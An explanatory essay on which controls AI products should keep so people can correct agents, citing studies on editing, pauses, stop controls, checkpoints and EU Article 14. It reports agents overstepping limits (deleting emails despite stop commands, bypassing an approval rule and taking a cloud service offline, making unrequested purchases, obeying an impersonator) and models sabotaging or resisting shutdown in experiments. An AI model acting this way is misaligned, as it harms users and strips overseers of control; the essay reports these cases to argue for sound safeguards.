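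The individual cases are more informative because they show why people noticed late. In 17 of the 30, the control the person relied on worked as its developers had built it, but the person couldn't see what it covered. One Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project subfolder. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, but the agent was editing them through shell commands. One command put an invisible character into a file, and the damaged version reached the backups before the user noticed it days later. The user had no reason to watch those edits closely, since the rules were supposed to cover them.

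Noticing during the action didn't always help either. People fully contained the problem in 6 of the 30 incidents and partly contained it in 8. They tried and failed in another 8, and in the rest they didn't try or the outcome is unknown. One Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits nobody had requested and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its changes with a command that can erase unsaved work, without first checking for any.

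## Can users be better off with fewer controls?

Users are sometimes better off with fewer controls. If an AI is usually right and people can't tell when it is wrong, their changes will tend to make its work worse. A control also takes attention from everyone who sees it, including people who never use it. But most of the evidence supports hiding or limiting controls, not deleting them, and results for the average user are a poor guide to what helps someone who has already found a mistake.

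### Shneiderman and Maes

Interface researchers were arguing about this in the 1990s, and designers still disagree. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects themselves. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents that act on a person's behalf, based on that person's preferences.

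Shneiderman wanted every action to be quick, incremental and reversible, and to show its effect on the screen within a tenth of a second. In a display he showed of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some odd lines first looked like a software bug but turned out to be drug arrests made on one day in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display. His main concern was that people should take responsibility for their decisions, which he thought they would do only if they felt in control of them. According to a press release from CHI 97 (1997), one of the two conferences that hosted the debate, people also want a sense of accomplishment.

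Maes replied that computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited number of files, and its owner had put each of them there. The web was vast, disorganized and constantly changing. Users were also less expert than before and had more to keep track of. She argued that people have no choice but to delegate once their workload passes a certain point.

She also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the debate, and almost every picture came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Autofocus usually saves most people effort, but the photographer has to know how to tell the camera what to focus on.

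Today's AI agents do much of what Maes described. Her argument supports delegating work, which doesn't require giving up the means to correct it. A professor who hands a task to a student, for example, can still edit the student's draft.

### What an unused control costs

Companies often justify removing a control by saying that few people use it. In the main experiment by Hsu and colleagues, only about 30 percent of the people given a popularity slider for their social media feed used it. They had 60 seconds to browse a feed the researchers had put together. In follow-up tests with regular Twitter users looking at their own feeds, 60 to 67 percent used the slider. The difference may come from the different pool of participants, but people may also use settings more when they care about the result.

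Controls may not do much for people outside the laboratory, either. *The Illusion of Control* found that using the existing controls on social media had little effect on how satisfied people were with their feeds. Many preferred improvised methods, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

Suppose a button saves ten minutes for one user in 200, and the rest never use it. The average saving is three seconds per user. If the button takes up four seconds of each user's attention, users are worse off on average. Extra options can also leave people unsure what a system is doing. Pilots and drivers, for example, have mistaken one mode for another.

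If designers instead move the button into a menu, and finding it there takes 20 seconds, the one user in 200 who needs it still saves more than nine and a half minutes, and the others lose almost nothing. That user would lose the full ten minutes if the button were deleted. Low use is therefore a better reason to hide a control than to delete it, but only if the people who need the control know that it exists.

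### Letting people change a forecast

A control can also make people more willing to use a good system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had scored on a standardized maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and estimated the student's percentile (the share of test-takers the student had outscored). They could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

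Participants could also get forecasts from a statistical model built on data from thousands of students. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Two other groups had the same choice but could make limited changes to the model's forecasts if they chose the model. Everyone decided before seeing any forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested tighter limits on the changes.

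| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |

In both experiments, the groups that could change the forecasts were more accurate than the group that couldn't, because more of their members used the model. In the first experiment, another group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. This group also did better than the group that had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all.

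A third experiment assigned 818 people to one of three methods for ten forecasts: using the model alone, changing its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or changing them without limit. Unlimited changes made the forecasts less accurate than the model alone. Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who made limited changes were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who made unlimited changes were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5.

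By a rough estimate from these figures, a control can be worth having even if people use it badly, because more people then use the model. If 32 percent of people use the unchanged model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 22.5 percentiles. If 76 percent use the model because they can make limited changes, the average error falls to 19.5. Even if those 76 percent made unlimited changes, it would be 21.3. The estimate combines figures from different experiments, and the people who chose each method may have differed in skill.

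Being able to change the model's forecasts also made people more willing to give up that option. Of those who had changed forecasts in the first round, 30 percent chose to use the model alone in the second, compared with 12 percent of those who had been required to use its forecasts unchanged. Part of the gap may come from feedback, since people who couldn't change the forecasts hadn't made any of their own and hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs could be.

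Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also ran a version with about 2,000 people in which some chose whether to use a model's forecasts and others chose whether to use an earlier participant's. Letting people change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who used the other person's from 21 to 41 percent.

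### Why a little control was enough

In an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suggested that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect a mistake. Many people accept that a model forecasts better than they do on average, but expect it to miss exceptions. If they agree in advance to use every forecast unchanged, they have to accept some errors they think they could have prevented. People reacted in much the same way to a human forecaster, so the problem doesn't seem to be a dislike of machines.

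That explains why people wanted some control, but not why almost as many accepted a limit of 2 percentiles as a limit of 10. They may not have wanted to make large changes. People allowed to move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.0 on average, compared with 2.6 for those allowed 5 and 1.3 for those allowed 2. They also had to choose before seeing a forecast they disagreed with, so they may have thought more about whether they could make changes than about how large the changes could be. The researchers didn't test limits below 2 percentiles or between 10 and unlimited.

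For AI products, the result supports both sides. The group that couldn't make changes had something close to an accept-or-abort interface, and more than half of them rejected a model that would have done better than their own judgment. A company that removes editing could put people off a good product in the same way. But the result also suggests it could replace a full editor with a very limited one without losing many users.

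That would be little help to anyone who had found a serious error, because a change of 2 percentiles can't do much about a forecast that is off by 40. Participants rarely had a strong reason to make a large change, because they knew nothing about the students that the model didn't know. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large changes can improve forecasts when people have information the model lacks. Users of AI products often have such information, such as which sheet in a workbook holds the current prices.

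### When people make good answers worse

The broadest evidence against giving people the last word comes from studies that compare people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

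The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent. Together they were 69 percent accurate, four fewer correct answers per 100 reviews than the AI alone. When the same experiment used bird pictures, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people were 81 percent accurate, and together they were 90 percent accurate.

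A little algebra shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of its answers right. A person reviewing them spoils a share *s* of the right answers and corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones. The changes improve the overall result only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

which means that r/s has to be greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the person has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95 percent accuracy, the ratio is 19, and at 99 percent it is 99. A reviewer who spoils just one good answer in a hundred would then have to catch almost every mistake to avoid doing harm. The same reasoning favours a classifier over human approval if the classifier is much more accurate, as Anthropic's was in its test with dangerous commands.

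*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, so there was some reason to think the loss might be fading. But the loss reappeared in an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

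Neither analysis compares products with and without editing. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Most of the tasks involved choosing between fixed options, and in those the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, they did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Writing a report or building a spreadsheet is closer to the creation tasks.

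The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people may do better by taking over the parts they understand than by judging everything the AI produces. Paid online workers, who take part in many such experiments, benefited less from AI than other people did. An expert using a familiar tool may therefore benefit more from AI than the average participant.

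More importantly, the average includes every change people make, good or bad. Someone who thinks a hotel review "sounds fake" is mostly guessing, but someone who has traced a wrong total to a formula that reads the wrong column knows that the AI made a mistake, however rarely it makes them. Removing the edit button would stop both people from making changes. A company could instead discourage guesses by asking for confirmation, or by showing how often the AI is right, and still let the second person fix the formula.

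### Settings that do nothing

Users are probably better off without a control that only appears to work. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that people often blamed themselves when a feed didn't match the settings they had chosen, even when the settings worked at random. A useless control can therefore waste people's time and keep them from seeing that the product is at fault.

Users may not miss such a control much either. Hsu and colleagues estimated that having a slider raised satisfaction by only 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. The earlier study may have found a larger effect because it showed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled the feed gave people something new to read.

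In the follow-up tests by Hsu and colleagues, people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, but didn't enjoy the feed more. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed if they wanted to. It is reasonable to value that option if the control works, since people can't know in advance when they will need it.

Controls that do nothing may also fool fewer people than designers assume. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, which found that having a choice rarely made people expect a better outcome unless it improved their chances. But the experiments involved choices such as picking between lottery tickets with the same odds. They don't show how people would judge a complicated AI product, where it is much harder to see whether a setting has any effect.

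### Choosing the words but not the ideas

A control that works can still give people too much confidence. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing short essays on whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested how the text might continue. Writers could accept, ignore or edit the suggestion. The researchers had secretly given the assistant an opinion for or against social media.

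In 19 interviews, writers said they felt in control because they could always reject or change the text. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position but wasn't worried, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Another denied that the assistant had influenced them because they had turned down some of its suggestions. But writers could only judge the ideas the assistant offered, and reading those ideas interrupted their own. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

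Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in its users' essays. The odds of writing about a topic were about four times as high for writers who had seen at least one suggestion on it. Their odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

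Some of this probably reflects writers influencing the assistant, because it based its suggestions on what they had already written. But writers with the critical assistant covered different topics from writers with the favourable one, which is good evidence that the suggestions influenced the writers too. The effect may be weaker with an assistant whose suggestions are less one-sided.

On average, writers took 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, partly because they had to read and judge its suggestions. One trained writer became angry because the assistant kept offering examples when the essay still needed an introduction, and tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. An option to turn suggestions off for a few minutes would have been more useful than an option to edit them.

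These findings support showing writers fewer suggestions, but not limiting their ability to edit. If the writers had been unable to edit the text, they would have seen the same ideas and had less chance to qualify them. One writer, for example, deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is good for society. The study does show that being able to correct a text afterwards doesn't replace deciding what it should be about.

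### An editor that didn't improve the headlines

The most direct evidence for leaving out an edit control comes from a study of news headlines, *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023). Forty people with writing or editing experience produced headlines for 20 articles. Ten worked without AI, and the other 30 used one of three versions of a tool based on GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. The first version offered three headlines to pick from. The second also let writers choose which keywords the headlines should emphasize, and the third added an editor for changing the chosen headline. Twenty evaluators then ranked the results alongside the published headlines and some that the AI had written alone.

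| How the headline was made | Average rank (1 is best, 6 is worst) | Times ranked last, out of about 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Published with the article | 3.2 | 38 |
| AI alone | 3.2 | 37 |
| Writer chose keywords, then picked a headline | 3.4 | 58 |
| Writer chose keywords, picked a headline and could edit it | 3.4 | 58 |
| Writer picked one of three headlines | 3.7 | 75 |
| Writer alone | 3.8 | 98 |

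The editor slowed the work and didn't improve the rankings. Nine of the ten people who had it used it, and on average they changed 8.5 of their 20 headlines. Choosing keywords in advance improved the headlines and took little time. If average quality and speed were all that mattered, a company would have good reason to keep the keywords and drop the editor.

Neither the people with the editor nor those who wrote everything themselves felt significantly more in control. Ding and colleagues suspect they asked the wrong question. Participants rated the statement "I could influence the final headlines", which was true for everyone, even those who could only pick one of three headlines. Each person also tried just one version of the tool, so they had nothing to compare it with. With ten people per version, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

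The rankings may also not reflect why writers made their edits. One writer changed "Is your lawn ruining the environment?" to ask whether the lawn was contributing to climate change. Another changed "expulsion" to "penalties" in a line about what soldiers were avoiding. Evaluators who want an attractive headline may not reward this caution, but a journalist who has to defend the story might insist on it. One participant also wanted more control, so that they could go back, change the keywords and see how the headlines changed.

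Even the AI's own headlines came last in about 9 percent of the rankings. Knowing that the AI usually writes good headlines doesn't help an editor who can see that a particular one is wrong.

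## Which controls must a product keep for people to be able to correct it?

People can correct an AI agent if they can limit what it may do, redirect or stop it while it works, and repair the part that went wrong. How much control a product needs to offer depends mainly on what its agent can damage. An agent whose actions are easy to undo needs few checks beforehand, but one that spends money or deletes data needs firm limits and a pause before the final step.

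### How the incident taxonomy was made

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gives the broadest collection of cases in which people lacked such controls. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for cases involving agents, then checked the source reports for 950 candidates. They kept 695 cases in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and ended with twelve types of failure.

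An incident can belong to several types. Besides the 81 cases of insufficient control and the 38 of limited visibility, there were 42 in which an attempt to stop the agent or take over failed, and 42 in which nobody could effectively repair the result.

Limited visibility may be more common than these reports suggest, because a person who never learns what an agent did cannot report it. The taxonomy also counts Alexa speakers and chatbots as agents, and in 453 of the 695 incidents the user was involved in everything the system did. A random sample of 280 records from outside the candidate list contained 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 cases. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

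A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, start deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent it repeated commands to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

In another case, the design company Figma found that its Make Design tool kept producing copies of Apple's Weather app in response to generic requests. Figma had no narrower way to prevent the copying, so it disabled the whole feature. This example is less directly about users' controls, since it was the company that lacked an intermediate option, but everyone who used the tool for other designs lost it.

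Wang and colleagues recommend letting users limit, stop and reverse an agent's actions, but these controls don't let a user change one part of the work. If only one formula is wrong, a user who can undo everything the spreadsheet agent did still has to re-prompt it.

### Limits outside the model

Software outside the model can limit what an agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes email. Such an agent doesn't need to send or delete anything, so its connection to the mail service should only allow reading. An agent that tidies an inbox could similarly be allowed to archive messages but not erase them.

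Software can also limit how long an agent works and how much it spends. The coding agent in *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) checks three limits before every step: its own budget, the combined budget for all agents, and the number of steps. Since the check comes before the step, one expensive step can still exceed the budget.

Limits protect only against harm that somebody foresaw, and an agent may acquire more access than anyone intended. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions when assigned to fix a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. But if limits are too tight, users who keep running into them may remove them altogether.

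### Pauses before consequential steps

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. A pause before payment would have prevented this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists other actions that may justify a pause, such as sending email to outsiders, changing a live database and releasing code.

During a pause, the agent can continue work that doesn't depend on the user's answer if the software tracks which actions depend on each other. For example, a shopping agent waiting for approval to buy a tent could keep comparing sleeping bags, but shouldn't order a groundsheet to fit the tent.

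Controls can offer more than a yes-or-no choice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes six ways for software to interrupt an agent: pausing it, modifying an action, narrowing its permissions, referring the decision to a person, deferring the decision, and rolling back. Designers can combine these, for example by pausing the agent and then modifying its action.

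A pause for approval helps only if the software recognises that a step is consequential and the user reads the request. Pausing too often causes approval fatigue, which makes users less likely to read the requests.

### Steering and stopping

A steering message becomes part of the text the model works from. This suits a correction such as "use this year's prices", but the model may misread the message or give it too little weight. A stop command sent as an ordinary message can fail in the same way.

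*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why a stop control should act on the program that carries out the model's requests rather than on the model. When a model "sends an email," it only writes a request, and the program with access to the mail account sends the message. Revoking the program's password or cutting its connection therefore works whatever the model writes. Perez cites an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. That experiment was artificial, and a test with more ordinary situations found resistance to shutdown about 16 percent of the time. Even the lower rate is too high to rely on the model's cooperation.

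A stop command also has to come from someone authorized to give it. In another case Perez describes, an agent deleted its files and shut itself down on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Even a reliable stop control can leave a job half done, with new prices for some customers and old ones for the rest. Designers can reduce this risk by grouping database changes so that all take effect or none do. This doesn't work for a batch of emails once some have been sent.

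### Localized edits

Localized edits work best when the user understands what each part of a result does. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents an image editor called Atelier. If a user asks for a more dramatic photo, Atelier's AI chooses sliders for properties such as contrast, sets their starting values, and can attach them to one area, such as the sky. The user can then adjust or remove each slider.

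Twelve people with image-editing experience tried these AI-chosen controls and a version where they set up the controls themselves. They strongly preferred the AI's help and often changed its proposals, but felt significantly less in control when using it. Interviews suggested that some didn't understand why the AI had picked a particular slider or value. The study had no version without sliders, so it doesn't show what people would lose if they could only accept or reject the image.

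### Branches, checkpoints and actions outside the program

A checkpoint saves the state of the work so the user can return to it. Sen's agent does each task on a separate branch in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The programmer can inspect the result before combining it with the main project, or delete the branch and leave the project unchanged.

Returning to a checkpoint can restore files the program manages, but it doesn't recall an email or refund a payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that it can also erase the agent's record of an action whose effect still exists elsewhere. If an agent orders a printer and the user then returns to a checkpoint from before the order, the agent may order a second one. The shop can prevent this if every order carries a unique number and the shop ignores repeated numbers. But an agent deals with many outside services, and *Safe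 to Resume?* found no general mechanism that keeps them all consistent with the agent's checkpoints.

Researchers have given such reversals little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory over time and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism, and even fewer that could undo outside effects. These are mostly research systems, so the share may be different among commercial products.

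Products can at least tell users what undoing an action will and won't restore. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into three kinds. Clearing a draft is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can correct it, although people may already have read the first. Deleting an archived account is irreversible. Before it rolls anything back, the proposed system shows which steps it can restore and marks the effects that will remain.

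### What intervenability adds to a stop button

Someone who can only switch a system off may leave it running because restarting it takes a lot of effort, or switch it off and forget to turn it on again. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) describes truck drivers whose emergency-braking assistant reacts when cars join the motorway close in front of them. Some drivers turn it off, forget to turn it back on, and lose its protection. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and shows the driver when it resumes.

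He calls this *intervenability*: people can temporarily change what an automated system does, in several ways, without shutting it down or permanently altering its settings. His six levels run from the least mental effort to the most:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system for a while | Halts automatic parking until some children have passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Drives through roadworks by hand |
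| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Has the car drive more slowly through scenic countryside |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to find out whether the alarm was needed |
| 5 | Changes what the system will do for a period | Reduces garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays household appliances until there is solar power |

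For AI agents, the most useful part of the idea may be that the change expires. A coding agent could let a user turn off permission prompts for one task, then restore them when the task ends. If the user turned them off for every task, the product could suggest a permanent change, which Herrmann would call reconfiguration.

But an agent should resume automatically only if the reason for the interruption has passed. Otherwise the user should decide. On flight 302, MCAS resumed by itself while its sensor reading was still wrong.

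Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. He knows of no product with a complete interface of this kind, and the problems such an interface should solve are rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The proposal is a reasonable checklist for designers, but nobody has shown that products built this way are easier to correct.

### Would accept or abort satisfy Article 14?

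The European Union's AI Act will require some of these controls in high-risk systems. These systems include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A coding or shopping agent would not normally count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to intervene or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

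An accept-or-abort interface might satisfy a narrow reading, since a person who refuses an output has disregarded it and a person who aborts has interrupted the system. But the word "or" is ambiguous. A law that says customers must be able to pay by cash or card may let the shop choose one method, or it may require the shop to accept both. If "or" has the second meaning here, a high-risk system must let its overseer disregard, override and reverse outputs.

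Suppose a hiring system ranks 200 applicants and wrongly places one near the bottom. An overseer who can only accept or discard the list must choose between an unfair ranking and no ranking. The broader reading better fits the requirement that oversight be effective, but the rules don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

Legal scholars offer some support for that view. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone prepared to monitor a system and intervene in it, and argues that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence in each decision. A person who routinely clicks "approve" wouldn't automatically qualify as an overseer. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, if an agent's irreversible actions posed an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, companies would need confirmation prompts, adjustable limits and, where feasible, an undo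 function. If the remaining risk is acceptable, Article 14 may not require intervention before each action.

Article 14 may also require more than some agents can provide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises it for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes that overseers do more of their work in advance. Perez notes that the Act leaves open who may order a stop, on what evidence, and what counts as a safe state.

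Companies still have time before the rules take effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance are still unfinished.

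### Regulating the interface directly

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng and colleagues argue that governments could require particular controls. Several countries already require marketing emails to include a way to unsubscribe, and accessibility laws require interfaces that people with disabilities can operate.

They suggest that users should be able to edit an agent's memory and write rules for when it must ask permission, as well as pause it and take over. They also want agents to show their plans and actions, to have the user watch during sensitive work, and to report whether their sandbox, the closed-off environment they run in, is still intact.

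Feng and colleagues would start with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide. In 2025 they gave sandbox reports as an example and treated visible thinking text as less urgent because many developers already showed it. A few months later, Claude Code began hiding that text by default. A regulator following this approach would therefore have to keep checking whether companies still offer the controls they provided voluntarily.

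They also recommend testing rules on real users, in case a requirement backfires, and having independent evaluators check that each control works. A rule that only required an "edit" button could leave users with one that does nothing. It would be better to have an evaluator change one step and check whether the other steps stay the same. Regulators could apply this test to many interfaces without prescribing their design.

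### Choosing controls for a coding agent and a shopping agent

The cost of a mistake after the action has happened is a good guide to where an agent should pause. A pause saves time on average if

p × d × T > c

where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the user catches it, T is the time saved by catching it before the action instead of afterwards, and c is the time spent checking.

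Suppose one action in 20 contains an error, and pausing for the user to check an action takes 10 seconds and catches half of the errors. If returning a wrong purchase takes 20 minutes, pausing before each purchase saves an average of 30 seconds. If undoing a wrong file edit takes one minute, pausing before each edit saves only 1.5 seconds, which is less than the check takes. Pausing can still be worthwhile when errors are rare but severe. If one deployment in 1,000 would cause 2,000 minutes of repairs, and users catch half of these errors, pausing before each deployment saves an average of one minute.

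For a skilled programmer and an ordinary online shopper, this leads to different choices:

| Control | Coding agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | No permission to delete live data | A spending cap on the payment account |
| Pauses | Before releasing code or changing live systems | Before payment |
| Steering and stopping | At any time, with the names of the files it reads in view | At any time before payment |
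| Localized edits | Any line of code | Any item, quantity or delivery address |
| Going back | A branch for each task and checkpoints within it | Cancellation and returns, with their deadlines |
| What the product could leave out | Prompts for ordinary file edits | Branches and edits to individual search steps |

The programmer can judge and repair code directly, so the agent can do a lot before anyone looks. An automatic classifier could replace most of the prompts for shell commands that might do harm, but it shouldn't be the only protection for live data. The enforced limit matters more there because it still holds if both the classifier and the programmer make a mistake.

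A shopper can correct an AI agent's order without knowing how the agent searched, because they know better than the agent which size fits and where the parcel should go. The payment screen should let them change those details and keep the rest of the basket. If the only options are "buy" and "cancel", a shopper who notices one wrong shoe size has to start the order again or buy the wrong shoes.

The same product may need different controls for different people and tasks. Someone who can't read code may do better with a working preview and a button that restores yesterday's version. They also need tighter limits on what the AI can do, because they can't easily judge whether to approve a change to a database. A shopping agent that books non-refundable flights should show the dates and passengers' names before every payment, while one that reorders the same groceries each week could buy them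 without asking, up to a fixed amount.
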